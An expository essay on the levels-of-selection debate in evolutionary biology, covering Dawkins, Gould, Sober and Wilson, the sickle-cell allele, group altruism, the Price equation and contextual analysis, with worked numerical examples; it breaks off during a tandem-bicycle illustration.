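In honeybees, the replicators are alleles. A colony reproduces when the old queen leaves with a swarm of workers and a daughter takes over the nest. The daughter has only half of her mother's alleles, and she mates with drones from other hives, so the colony she produces is not a copy of the old one. Individual bees are not copies of their parents either.

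In defence against large animals, the main interactor is the colony. If a bear breaks into the hive, the bees do well or badly together, and their fate determines whether the colony will produce new queens and drones. A spider may kill a worker alone on a flower, but she is unlikely to have offspring, so her death affects the spread of alleles mainly because the colony loses her work. In other situations individuals are interactors, as when young queens fight to the death over a nest and the winner's alleles spread at the expense of the loser's.

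Which entity bears an adaptation depends on the trait. A worker bee's barbed sting is part of her body, so in one sense she bears that adaptation, even though using it kills her. The system of dances that matches foraging to the hive's capacity for nectar belongs to the colony, since no single bee contains it. Godfrey-Smith notes that "bearing" an adaptation could mean either having the structure as a part or doing better because of it. Eyes are part of the animal they help, whereas the sting is part of the worker but helps the colony.

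Dawkins would say that the beneficiaries are the alleles that lead workers to sting, since copies of them survive in the new queens and drones. One could also say that the beneficiary is the line of colonies descended from the one the workers defended. Lloyd points out that Dawkins's definition of a beneficiary adds the condition that it must start the causal chain leading to the benefit. Alleles meet this condition more easily than lines of colonies do, but the condition comes from Dawkins's definition rather than from evidence about bees.

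Godfrey-Smith thinks there are facts about which entities survived and multiplied because of the bee's sting, but no further fact about which of them was the "ultimate" beneficiary. If he is right, a biologist who knew everything about how bees live, die and reproduce would have nothing left to learn about whom the sting is for.

Dawkins and his critics were often answering different questions. In a 1977 essay, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that selection acts on whole organisms and so cannot "see" single genes. He was talking about interactors, while Dawkins was talking about replicators and beneficiaries. A biologist can consistently hold that alleles are the replicators in a beehive, that the colony is the interactor when a bear attacks, and that the sting is part of the worker. Maynard Smith agreed in 2001 that much of the confusion came from people using the same terms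 to mean different things, but he feared it would not end easily.

Separating the questions resolves only some of the disagreement. Whether groups in nature are often interactors, and whether they have adaptations of their own, are factual questions. The disagreement is also about causes, since some critics hold that changes in gene frequency only record the results of selection that happens elsewhere.

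### Can there be selection without replicators?

Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can occur without replicators, although Dawkins and Hull both tended to write as if it always required them. Lewontin's conditions require only heredity, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. They can do so even if no offspring is a copy of its parent.

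Suppose the animals in a population have an average size of 100, and an animal's offspring are on average only half as far from that figure as the animal itself. In the standard formula,

change in the average = heritability × (average of the parents − average of the population),

where heritability is the strength of the resemblance, here 0.5. If only larger animals breed, and they average 110, the next generation averages 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105. The population has evolved by natural selection, though few of the young may be the same size as their parents. Perfect copying of size would be the special case in which heritability is 1.

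In real animals, genes are usually the replicators behind the resemblance between parent and offspring, but Godfrey-Smith uses a thought experiment to show that heredity does not require replicators. In it, an organism uses its DNA to make proteins and then breaks the DNA down. The proteins later serve as templates for new DNA, which goes to the offspring. Real cells cannot translate proteins back into DNA, but if they could, a change at either stage would be inherited. One might still call this a replicator that alternates between two forms. But if more stages were added, with more influences on each, eventually no identifiable structure would be responsible for the resemblance. There would still be heredity, and so there could still be selection, but there would be no replicator.

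Something like the simpler version occurs in birds that learn their songs. The song exists as sound, then as a pattern in a young bird's brain, then as sound again, and a mistake at either step can be passed on. Godfrey-Smith thinks that much of human culture spreads in more complicated ways still, and that true cultural replicators may therefore be rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have largely stopped trying to build a science of culture on memes.

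The best reply in defense of replicators is that selection may not achieve much without them. Fisher recognized part of the reason. If each offspring were a simple blend of two randomly paired parents, the variance of a trait would halve every generation. Less than a thousandth would remain after ten generations, and selection would have almost nothing to act on unless new variation kept appearing at a high rate. Genes do not blend, and Bergandi quotes Fisher's 1924 remark that they pass from generation to generation "entire and unchanged".

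In 1995, Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry made the related argument that evolution can keep producing new things only if it has replicators with an effectively unlimited range of forms. Some replicators can exist in only a few forms, so selection among them soon runs out of possibilities. But a stretch of DNA just 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences, and the cell's machinery can copy any of them.

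This is a good reason to think that eyes and stings could not have evolved without accurate copying. It does not show that selection itself requires accurate copying, and there is some reason to think that selection cannot require it. Cells copy DNA accurately because they have elaborate machinery that presumably evolved by selection from something that copied much less reliably. The reply also does not justify the first step of the argument from persistence, because accurate copying may be necessary for a sting to evolve without the sting being for the good of what is copied.

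## The bookkeeping objection and the averaging fallacy

Genic selectionists hold that biologists can always describe natural selection as selection among alleles, or that this is the best way to describe it. In 1980 the philosopher William Wimsatt asked whether such descriptions give the causes of evolution or are only "genetic bookkeeping". Bookkeeping would correctly record the results of selection without identifying their causes, just as a company's accounts can record a profit without explaining why the company made it.

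Gould took up the objection in a 1992 review for The New York Review of Books of Helena Cronin's *The Ant and the Peacock*, which defends the gene's-eye view. He wrote that "scribes are not agents, and bookkeeping is not causality". In his hypothetical example, the cat lineage once contained two groups of five species each. Ten million years later, every species in the first group has died out, and the second group has grown to fifteen species. The two groups had different genes, so gene frequencies in the lineage have changed, although all the competition was between species. A change at one level alters everything below it but may leave everything above it untouched. Genes are at the bottom, so every change shows up in them, whatever its cause.

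This is a good argument against inferring from a change in gene frequencies that selection acted on genes. It does not show that selection never acts on genes, and Gould agreed that some genes multiply inside organisms through selection among genes alone.

Gould's complaint that selection cannot "see" genes is less convincing. He argued that most traits of organisms come from interactions among many genes, so nobody could predict them by looking at the genes one at a time. Selection, he said, acts on those traits. Dawkins accepted that genes do not meet the environment directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that selection acts on their phenotypic effects and that the genes themselves need not be visible to it. The *cortex* allele cannot build a moth's wing by itself, but birds respond to the difference it makes. Gould's argument would be stronger for an allele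 that had no consistent effect on survival.

### The sickle-cell allele

Sober and Lewontin argued in a 1982 article that an allele's fitness can be an artefact of averaging over different situations, a number that does not correspond to any cause. Their main example was heterozygote superiority, in which organisms with two different alleles (heterozygotes) are fitter than organisms with two copies of either one (homozygotes).

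The best-known example is the sickle-cell allele, S, which alters the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, which kills many of them in childhood if untreated. People with one copy are usually healthy and much less likely to die of malaria. People with two copies of the ordinary allele, A, lack this protection.

Suppose that in a malarial region the chance of surviving to adulthood is 0.9 for AA children, 1.0 for AS children and 0.2 for SS children. (These figures are only illustrative.) Let *q* be the frequency of S. If people mate at random, a copy of S has another S as its partner with probability *q* and an A with probability 1 − *q*. The average fitnesses of the two alleles are therefore

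fitness of S = 1.0 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q*

fitness of A = 0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q*.

When S is rare, nearly all its copies are in healthy AS children, so it spreads. At a frequency of 1%, S has a fitness of 0.992 and A has 0.901. As S becomes more common, more of its copies are in SS children, and its fitness falls. At 30%, S has a fitness of 0.76 and A has 0.93, so S declines. The frequency of S settles at *q* = 1/9, where both alleles have a fitness of 0.911.

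Out of 8,100 births at this equilibrium, the numbers are as follows.

| Genotype | Births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 6,400 | 5,760 |
| AS | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| SS | 100 | 20 |

A child's chance of being among the 720 who died depended heavily on genotype. Yet of the 14,760 alleles the survivors carry, 1,640 are S, which is exactly one ninth, the same as at birth. A biologist who looked only at the alleles would find no difference in fitness and no change in frequency, and might conclude that selection had stopped.

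Sober and Lewontin concluded that selection here acts on genotypes, not alleles. Part of their case was a distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* it, which Sober later illustrated with a toy described in Krupp's *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (2024). The toy contains large white marbles, small grey ones, and a divider with holes that only the small ones fit through. After enough turning, the grey marbles collect on the far side. There has been selection of grey marbles, but selection only for small size, because colour doesn't affect which marbles get through.

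Sober and Lewontin argue that there is selection for something only if it is beneficial in every causally relevant context. S fails this test because it protects a child who also has A but usually kills a child who has two copies of S.

Averaging also loses information, as Naftali Weinberger points out in *Is There an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2011). Anyone who knows the genotypes' fitnesses and the allele frequencies can work out the alleles' fitnesses, but the alleles' fitnesses and frequencies aren't enough to work out the genotypes' fitnesses. For example, a second population could have the same average allele fitnesses as the malarial region at every frequency, even though its genotypes had different fitnesses. In this population, S would help its carriers when rare and harm them when common, perhaps because parasites adapt to it, and the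 fitness of AS would always be halfway between those of AA and SS. When S made up one ninth of the alleles, all three genotypes would be equally fit in the second population but would still differ greatly in fitness in the malarial region.

### Can one allele be part of another's environment?

Sterelny and the philosopher Philip Kitcher replied to Sober and Lewontin in "The Return of the Gene" (1988). They thought that requiring a gene to be beneficial in every context ruled out too much, since many undisputed cases of selection depend on context. In a wood with mostly sooty trees and some clean ones, dark moths would still spread, even though their wings exposed them on the clean trees.

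For an allele, Sterelny and Kitcher argued, one relevant part of the environment is the other allele at the same place on the paired chromosome. The sickle-cell case then involves two environments:

- Next to an A, a copy of S has a fitness of 1.0 and a copy of A has 0.9.
- Next to an S, a copy of S has a fitness of 0.2 and a copy of A has 1.0.

This version of the genic account no longer implies that selection stops at equilibrium. Selection favours S by 0.1 in the first environment and A by 0.8 in the second, but the two effects cancel because the first environment is eight times as common. The account also keeps all the information about genotypes, because its four numbers include the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS. Weinberger mentions a 2002 paper in which Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed that descriptions of this kind are mathematically equivalent to genotypic ones.

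Lloyd objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such accounts take their content from the higher-level descriptions they are supposed to replace. Her example is the *t* allele in mice. Biologists first discovered its effects on males and on whole groups, and a genic account then relabels the sterile males and the doomed groups as environments of *t*.

The order of discovery does not matter much here, since a description can be correct even if someone had to derive it from another. Lloyd's better point is that biologists must still find out which combinations of alleles, and which kinds of group, affect survival. That is a question about interactors, even if one calls them environments. Sterelny and Kitcher also wrote that "targets of selection" do not exist, but this doesn't follow from the possibility of redescribing them, and Lloyd notes that even Dawkins considered vehicles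 essential to natural selection.

It is also doubtful whether the sickle-cell case involves two levels of selection. The two alleles in an AS child live or die together, and a child who survives passes on each equally often, so neither gains at the other's expense within the body. As Weinberger reports, Sober and Wilson came to treat both descriptions of heterozygote superiority as describing selection among individuals, and Okasha denies that it is a clear example of a process that genic selectionists cannot explain. The case shows that averages can mislead, but it is a poor example of selection among organisms opposing selection among genes.

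### Do the two descriptions make different predictions?

If genic and genotypic models made different predictions, biologists could settle the dispute by observation. Brandon and Nijhout (2006), in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*, argued that their predictions do differ and that the genic models are wrong. Their argument depends on genetic drift, the chance fluctuation of gene frequencies, which is stronger in small populations. In the genotypic model, selection still acts at the equilibrium and counteracts drift, whereas in the genic model the two alleles are equally fit there, so selection is absent and only drift should change their frequencies.

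Brandon and Nijhout compared selection and drift using a rule of thumb from population genetics. Let *N* be the population size and *s* the fitness difference between heterozygotes and homozygotes. In the simple case they used, both kinds of homozygote are equally fit and the equilibrium is at 50%. They said that selection dominates if 4*Ns* is at least 10 and that drift dominates if it is at most 0.1. With 1,000 individuals and *s* = 0.1, 4*Ns* is 400, so selection easily dominates.

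They then applied the same thresholds to the fitness difference between the alleles, *s*\*. If one allele has frequency *p*, its disadvantage is

*s*\* = *s*(2*p* − 1) / (1 + *ps* − *s*).

At 50% this is zero, so by their rule the genic model must say that drift dominates.

Weinberger replies that the thresholds were meant for *s*, which stays the same at every frequency, and cannot simply be transferred to *s*\*, which does not. In the population just described, 4*Ns*\* is 0 when *p* is 50%, about 8 at 51% and about 83 at 60%. By Brandon and Nijhout's rule, drift would dominate at 50%, neither force at 51% and selection at 60%, although nothing about the organisms has changed. Weinberger compares transferring the thresholds to defining "much faster" as a difference of one kilometre per hour and then using one mile per hour instead. If the thresholds are properly converted, the genic and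 genotypic models agree at every frequency except exactly 50%, where the genic model makes no prediction, which is a gap rather than an error.

The sickle-cell figures support this reply. If chance raises the frequency of S from 11.1% to 13%, the fitness of S falls to 0.896 and that of A rises to 0.913, so selection lowers the frequency of S again. A genic selectionist who tracks how the alleles' fitnesses change with frequency will predict this. Brandon and Nijhout's objection works only against someone who measures those fitnesses at the equilibrium and assumes they stay the same.

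Lloyd makes a related criticism, that genic models cannot by themselves follow a population over time, because the alleles' fitnesses depend on the genotypes' fitnesses. Weinberger also thinks the genotypic model is more informative, though he rejects the claim that the genic model makes false predictions.

### Two groups of altruists

Averages can also conceal selection among groups. Sober and Wilson illustrate this with two groups of 100 individuals, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. Each individual would have 10 offspring if there were no altruism. An altruist gives up one of these and provides a benefit worth 5 offspring, which the other 99 members of the group share equally. If a group contains *n* altruists, then

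offspring of an altruist = 10 − 1 + 5(*n* − 1)/99

offspring of a selfish individual = 10 + 5*n*/99.

Suppose also that everyone reproduces asexually and that offspring are of the same type as their parent.

| | Group with 20 altruists | Group with 80 altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
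| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Altruists have fewer offspring than selfish individuals in both groups, and their share of each group falls. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51.6%, because the group with more altruists produces more offspring. Wilson, in *What Bret Weinstein Gets Wrong About Group Selection*, describes the overall result as a balance between selection among individuals within groups, which favours selfishness, and selection among groups, which favours altruism. (The Price equation splits the result into these two parts.)

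The last column correctly shows that altruists average more offspring, 12.38 against 11.62, but it does not follow that they have an individual advantage and that group selection plays no part. Sober and Wilson call this inference the averaging fallacy. Any type that spreads has a higher average fitness than its alternative, so by this reasoning group selection could never occur, even if every group without altruists died out and the rest survived. ProSocial World criticizes similar reasoning about genes as "naïve gene selectionism".

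The phrase "individual advantage" also suggests that an altruist gains by being altruistic, but in this example none does. An altruist in the second group has 12.99 offspring, but would have had 13.99 if she alone had been selfish. Altruists do better on average only because most of them live among other altruists. If each group had contained 50 altruists, with the same costs and benefits, the altruists' share of the population would have fallen from 50% to 47.8%.

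For the same reason, the rise to 51.6% will not last unless new groups keep forming and differ enough in how many altruists they contain. The example does not show how often real populations meet this condition.

Some of the disagreement about such cases is over what "altruism" means. Krupp notes that biologists who use inclusive fitness call a behaviour altruistic only if it reduces the actor's lifetime number of offspring, while those who study selection at several levels may only require that the actor does worse than the rest of its group. Suppose an animal in a group of four gives up one offspring to produce a benefit of 5 offspring, shared equally among all four. It gains 0.25 overall, while each of the others gains 1.25, so it is an altruist only by the second standard. In the two-group example, altruists meet both standards.

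A genic selectionist can accept all of this and still explain the result in terms of alleles. Suppose a single allele makes its carriers altruistic. An altruist in the example has 67 altruistic companions on average, and a selfish individual has 32. Copies of the altruism allele therefore receive help worth 3.38 offspring, compared with 1.62 for copies of the selfish allele. The difference of 1.77 is greater than the cost of 1, so the allele spreads. This explanation is correct, but it is not an alternative to group selection. The altruists have more altruistic companions because the groups differ, and that difference is also why one group outproduces the other.

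### Causes and beneficiaries

The bookkeeping objection defeats the claim that genes are the only causes of selection. In the malarial region, a child's survival depends on their combination of alleles, and in Sober and Wilson's example, the spread of altruism depends on how altruists are distributed among groups. We can call these combinations and groups part of the allele's environment, but the explanation still has to include them.

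Krupp adds that biologists need to know more than which allele spreads to understand an adaptation. In a population of fixed size, an allele can spread only by replacing its alternatives, so feeding relatives and poisoning rivals can change gene frequencies in the same way. But the two behaviors require quite different adaptations.

The objection does not show that genes are never causes. If an AA child had inherited S in place of one of her A alleles, she would have been better protected against malaria. Alleles affect survival in both examples, although their effect depends on what surrounds them.

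It also does not refute the claim that genes are the long-term beneficiaries of selection. Dawkins regarded the survival of replicators and the selection of vehicles as two aspects of one process. Lloyd explains that Dawkins distinguished the factual question of whether selection is more effective among organisms or among groups from his own proposal about what "unit of selection" ought to mean. That proposal is compatible with every death in the sickle-cell table. The children who survive malaria because they have one copy of S will eventually die, while S remains in the population. Without the protection, S would decline until only new mutations replenished it, so it is reasonable to count S as a beneficiary even though a child needs both S and A to be healthy and protected.

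## Selection at two levels at once: the Price equation

In the two-group example, altruists lost ground inside both groups but gained ground overall. George Price's equation splits such a result into a part from selection within groups and a part from selection between them. He published the equation in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. Sober (2008), in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, recounts that Hamilton had wanted group selection "treated with reserve" because it had no mathematical foundation, and that Price's work changed his mind.

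### Deriving the equation

Sort the members of a population into types. Let *q* be the frequency of a type, *z* the value of some trait in that type, such as body size, and *w* its fitness, here the number of offspring per member. A bar marks an average over the whole population. A type's share of the next generation is then *q*′ = *q w* / *w̄*. Offspring may differ from their parents, so let Δ*z* be the average trait of a type's offspring minus the type's own trait. The population average changes by

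Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*′(*z* + Δ*z*) − Σ *q z* = Σ (*q*′ − *q*) *z* + Σ *q*′ Δ*z*.

Replacing *q*′ with *q w* / *w̄* gives the usual form of the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

E stands for an average over the population. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average product of each member's deviation from average fitness and its deviation from the average trait value. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.

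Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two parts selection and transmission. The selection term is the change that occurs because some parents have more offspring than others. The transmission term is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents, with each parent counted in proportion to its number of offspring. In the population whose average size was 100, only larger animals bred. These parents averaged 110 and their offspring 105, so the selection term is +10, the transmission term is −5, and the total change is +5.

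The same event can fall under either term, depending on what counts as a member of the population. The *t* allele, for example, gets into more than its share of a male mouse's effective sperm. This gain is part of the transmission term if the members are mice, and part of the selection term if they are alleles inside a mouse.

The equation follows from definitions, so it is always true, and some critics think this makes it empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in different forms, and that a new form can reveal relations that were hidden in the old one. The critics are right that the equation is not a predictive model. It covers a single step,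 and working out the next requires further assumptions, such as how new groups form. But it can still help analyse a change whose size is already known.

### Splitting the change between groups

Now suppose the population consists of groups of equal size. Let *W* be the average fitness of a group's members and *Z* their average trait. If we treat whole groups as the members of the population, the selection term becomes Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *w̄*. The transmission term then contains the change in each group's average, and Frank explains that one can apply the Price equation to that change as well. If offspring are of the same type as their parents, the result is

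Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *w̄* + E[Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group] / *w̄*,

where E is now an average over groups.

In the altruism example, let *z* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish individual, so that *z̄* is the proportion of altruists. The groups average 10.8 and 13.2 offspring per member, respectively 1.2 below and above the overall average of 12. Their proportions of altruists are 0.2 and 0.8, respectively 0.3 below and above the overall proportion of 0.5. The covariance between groups is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36.

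Within a group, the covariance is the proportion of altruists times the proportion of selfish members times the difference in their fitness. An altruist has 1.05 fewer offspring than a selfish member of the same group, so in both groups this comes to 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1.05) = −0.168. Dividing by the average fitness gives

- between groups: 0.36 / 12 = +0.030
- within groups: −0.168 / 12 = −0.014
- total: +0.016.

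This is the rise from 50% to 51.6%, now with a size for each of the two opposing effects.

### Two meanings of group fitness

Here a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its members have. Krupp distinguishes this from the number of new groups that a group founds. The two measures can rank groups differently. For example, if one group produces 1,320 young that settle in two large groups, and another produces 1,080 that settle in five small ones, the first is fitter by its members' average output and the second by its number of daughter groups.

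The appropriate meaning depends on what one wants to explain. Models of altruism usually track how common a type of individual becomes, so they use the members' average output. Sober notes that the number of daughter groups matters more for selection among species, and for explaining how free-living cells came to form multicellular organisms. Selection based on the number of daughter groups can accumulate changes only if those groups resemble their parent groups. The two-level equation above does not require groups to reproduce, and its between-group term would be the same if every group dissolved as soon as its young were born.

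### Fast zebras in slow herds

Groups can differ in fitness merely because some contain more fit individuals, so the between-group term does not necessarily measure the amount of group selection. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, explain that both Price and Hamilton seem to have read the term as that amount.

Sober gives the example of two groups of zebras, one all fast and the other all slow. The fast group is less likely to go extinct. All the variation in fitness is between the groups, so by the Price equation there is only group selection. Yet, as with Williams's herd of fleet deer, the fast group may survive better just because each fast zebra is better at escaping lions, whichever group it is in.

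In a milder version, a fast zebra always has 12 offspring and a slow one always has 10, and two herds of 100 contain 20 and 80 fast zebras. The herds average 10.4 and 11.6 offspring per member. The proportion of fast zebras rises by 0.045, and the between-group term makes up 0.016 of that, or 36%. The between-group term would be zero if each herd contained 50 fast zebras, and it would make up the whole change if one herd contained all 100. The total would be 0.045 in every case, because a zebra's herd doesn't affect how many offspring it has.

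In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha calls such an effect a cross-level by-product, meaning a covariance between trait and fitness at one level that results from selection at another. The altruists' gain was different, because mixing their two groups evenly would have turned it into a loss of 2.2 percentage points.

### Contextual analysis

Contextual analysis is meant to remove these by-products. It fits an equation for individual fitness,

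*w* = *a* + *b*₁*z* + *b*₂*Z*,

where *b*₁ measures how fitness changes with an individual's own trait when the group's average stays the same, and *b*₂ measures how it changes with the group's average when the individual's own trait stays the same. On this approach there is group selection only if *b*₂ is not zero and the groups differ in *Z*. The change in the population average splits into an individual part, *b*₁Var(*z*) / *w̄*, and a group part, *b*₂Var(*Z*) / *w̄*, where Var is the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean.

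For the zebras, *b*₁ is 2 and *b*₂ is 0, so contextual analysis correctly finds no group selection. For the altruists, *b*₁ is −1.05 and *b*₂ is +5.05, which makes the individual part −0.022 and the group part +0.038. The total is still +0.016, but both parts are larger in magnitude than in the Price split. A group with many altruists also has many members who lose fitness by helping, which lowers the group's average fitness. This loss is included in the between-group part of the Price split, but in the individual part of contextual analysis. That individual part equals the 2.2-point loss that would have occurred if the groups had been evenly mixed.

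Some field biologists prefer contextual analysis for this reason. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, examined how each male's fitness related to his own aggression and to the average aggression in his pool. It counted as group selection only the differences in fitness that the pool's average explained beyond the male's own aggression.

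The method would not work on Sober's original zebras, because every fast zebra was in the fast herd and every slow one in the slow herd. To separate the effect of a zebra's own speed from that of its herd, researchers would need to observe some slow zebras among fast ones, or the reverse.

Gardner's more basic objection is that contextual analysis does not measure group selection in the traditional sense, because it explains the fitness of individuals and not of groups. That is a fair point about terminology, but it does not solve the problem that the zebra example poses for the Price split. Frank doubts that the two methods are rivals, since one can derive the contextual version by substituting an equation for fitness into Price's covariance. He is right about the algebra, but the two splits still give different answers for how much of the change was due to groups.

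### Soft selection

Contextual analysis also has a problem case, which biologists call soft selection, where individuals compete within their groups but every group has the same output. Suppose each group lives on a separate patch of food that supports exactly 1,000 young, however good its members are at competing. Strong competitors always have two more offspring than weak competitors in the same group. In a group of 100 with 20 strong members, the strong have 11.6 offspring each and the weak have 9.6. With 80 strong members, the strong have 10.4 each and the weak have 8.4.

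All the groups have the same fitness, so the Price split shows no group selection, and most biologists who discuss the case agree that there is none. But an individual does worse among strong competitors than among weak ones, so *b*₂ is −2, which counts as group selection against strength in contextual analysis.

| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group part | Contextual: individual part | Total |
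|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | +0.030 | −0.014 | +0.038 | −0.022 | +0.016 |
| Zebras | +0.016 | +0.029 | 0 | +0.045 | +0.045 |
| Soft selection | 0 | +0.032 | −0.018 | +0.050 | +0.032 |

The biologist Charles Goodnight and colleagues accepted the contextual result, arguing in 1992 that soft selection does involve group selection because an individual's fitness depends on its group. Their argument has some merit, because the grouping does affect evolution. If the groups had been evenly mixed, strong competitors would have gained 0.050 instead of 0.032. But if group selection means selection that occurs because some groups do better than others, soft selection cannot be an example.

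Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about what causes fitness. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait has the same direct effect on its bearer in any group. The Price split assumes that the trait affects how well its bearer competes against other members of its group, so fitness depends on how far the individual is above or below the group's average. They conclude that neither method is right in general, and that data on traits and fitness alone cannot show which is right in a particular case. For the strong competitors, 10 + 2*z* − 2*Z* and 10 + 2(*z* − *Z*) are the same formula for fitness, so they fit any data equally well.

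An experiment might decide between contextual analysis and the Price split. Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams, aggressive males mate more often, but females tend to leave patches where males are aggressive, which leaves every male there with fewer mates. Thies and Watson suggest preventing the females from leaving, which would remove this effect on the whole patch. If a male's success then depended only on his own aggression, contextual analysis would be the better method. If it still depended on his neighbours' aggression, he would be competing with them for the same females, and the Price split would be better. Thies and Watson add that such experiments may not always be practical, and that in some species neither method's assumptions may be true.

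### Why a correct identity leaves the cause open

The same difficulty arises in a population without groups, because a trait can covary with fitness without affecting it. In Sober's sorting toy, for example, a marble's colour is correlated with whether it gets through the holes, but only because colour is correlated with size.

Okasha and Otsuka identify a further problem, which remains even if we count any covariance with fitness as selection. To measure how much a factor contributed to a change, we have to ask what would have happened without it. In the population with an average size of 100, the selection term was +10. But if every animal had bred equally, the next generation would have averaged 100 instead of 105, so selection made a difference of only 5. If offspring had been just like their parents, the average would have been 110, so imperfect transmission made a difference of −5.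 These differences add up to zero, although the average actually rose by 5. Selection and transmission interact here because the larger parents have the offspring that fall furthest short of them, so there is no single correct way to divide the total change between the two causes.

They conclude that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if one adds assumptions about what affects what. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* (2026), the philosopher Clark Glymour criticizes their use of hypothetical changes as poorly justified. He prefers partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side, which measure how much the result would change if one quantity changed slightly and the others stayed the same. But the algebra cannot show whether a real population's fitnesses could change while everything else stayed the same, because that depends on what causes what.

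## Is there a fact about the level of selection?

The Price equation and contextual analysis divide the same change in different ways, and the algebra favours neither. Perhaps one division is right and biologists need more evidence to tell which, or perhaps there is nothing to find out. There are four positions to keep apart:

- Realism: each case of selection has one correct answer about where selection acts. The answer can be "at two levels at once", and it can differ from case to case.
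- Pluralism: several descriptions of one case, at different levels, can all be correct, even about its causes.
- Conventionalism: the descriptions are ways of keeping accounts, and biologists choose between them for convenience.
- Genic monism: the answer is always the gene.

In the example of the two groups of altruists, a realist might say that selection between groups favoured altruism and selection within groups opposed it. A pluralist accepts this, but equally accepts an account in which individuals do well or badly depending on their companions. A conventionalist thinks that neither account contains any causal information that the other lacks. A genic monist says that selection really acted on the altruism allele. Frank comes close to conventionalism about the Price equation in a 1998 passage that Krupp quotes: "Partitions are simply notational conventions and tools of reasoning."

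The labels can be misleading, because Sober and Wilson also call themselves pluralists. They use the word to mean that selection acts at several levels in nature, which a realist can accept.

### The Necker cube

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins was close to genic monism. He called the gene "the nearest thing we have to a fundamental, independent agent of evolution" (quoted in Krupp). Six years later, he opened *The Extended Phenotype* more modestly, by comparing his view and the usual view centred on organisms to two ways of seeing a Necker cube. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube whose front and back faces seem to swap places every few seconds. Both ways of seeing it fit the drawing equally well, so neither is the true one. Dawkins said that his view was likewise not provably more correct than the usual one, and he doubted that any experiment could prove his view.

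If the gene's view and the organism's view are like the two cubes, then biologists can claim only that looking at evolution from the gene's side helps them notice things, not that they discovered that the gene, rather than the organism, is the unit of selection. However, Dawkins still held that only replicators benefit in the long run, and he still treated the choice between organisms and groups as a factual question.

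### Translating between individuals and groups

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, showed that one can also switch between describing selection at the level of organisms and at the level of groups. In their model, individuals of two types, A and B, gather in groups of size *n* each generation. They reproduce asexually and die, and their offspring form new groups.

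One description assigns fitness only to individuals and treats the group as part of their surroundings. In a group with *i* members of type A, each A has α*ᵢ* offspring and each B has β*ᵢ*. The other description assigns fitness to the group, which has π*ᵢ* offspring in total, and adds the fraction φ*ᵢ* of them that are A. The group's numbers follow from the individuals' numbers:

π*ᵢ* = *i*α*ᵢ* + (*n* − *i*)β*ᵢ*

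φ*ᵢ* = *i*α*ᵢ* / π*ᵢ*

The individuals' numbers also follow from the group's:

α*ᵢ* = φ*ᵢ*π*ᵢ* / *i*

β*ᵢ* = (1 − φ*ᵢ*)π*ᵢ* / (*n* − *i*).

Their first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If we read the usual payoffs as numbers of offspring, the two descriptions are as follows.

| Pair | Per cooperator (α) | Per defector (β) | Pair's total (π) | Cooperators' share (φ) |
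|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | – | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two cooperators | 3 | – | 6 | 1 |

Suppose 100 cooperators and 100 defectors pair up at random, making 25 pairs of cooperators, 50 mixed pairs and 25 pairs of defectors. Counting by individuals, the 50 cooperators paired with each other have 3 offspring each and the 50 in mixed pairs have none, for a total of 150. The 50 defectors in mixed pairs have 5 each and the other 50 have 1 each, for a total of 300. Counting by pairs, the cooperator pairs produce 150 offspring, all cooperators, while the mixed pairs produce 250 and the defector pairs 50, all defectors. Either way, cooperators fall from a half to a third of the population. Predicting the generation after that requires knowing how the new pairs form, under both descriptions.

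The equations also apply inside an organism if the two alleles at one place on its chromosomes are treated as a group. Normally each allele in a heterozygote goes to half of the offspring, so φ₁ is 0.5. For the *t* allele in male mice, φ₁ is about 0.85.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching back and forth between the descriptions, which they call "gestalt-switching pluralism", because each makes some facts easier to see. They illustrate this with a tandem bicycle contest in which two riders split a $20 prize if they finish in time. Each can spend a dollar on special shoes. If neither does, they have no chance of winning and expect nothing. If one does, they have a 50% chance, so the rider with the shoes expects $4 and the other expects $5. If both do, they are certain to win and expect $9 each.

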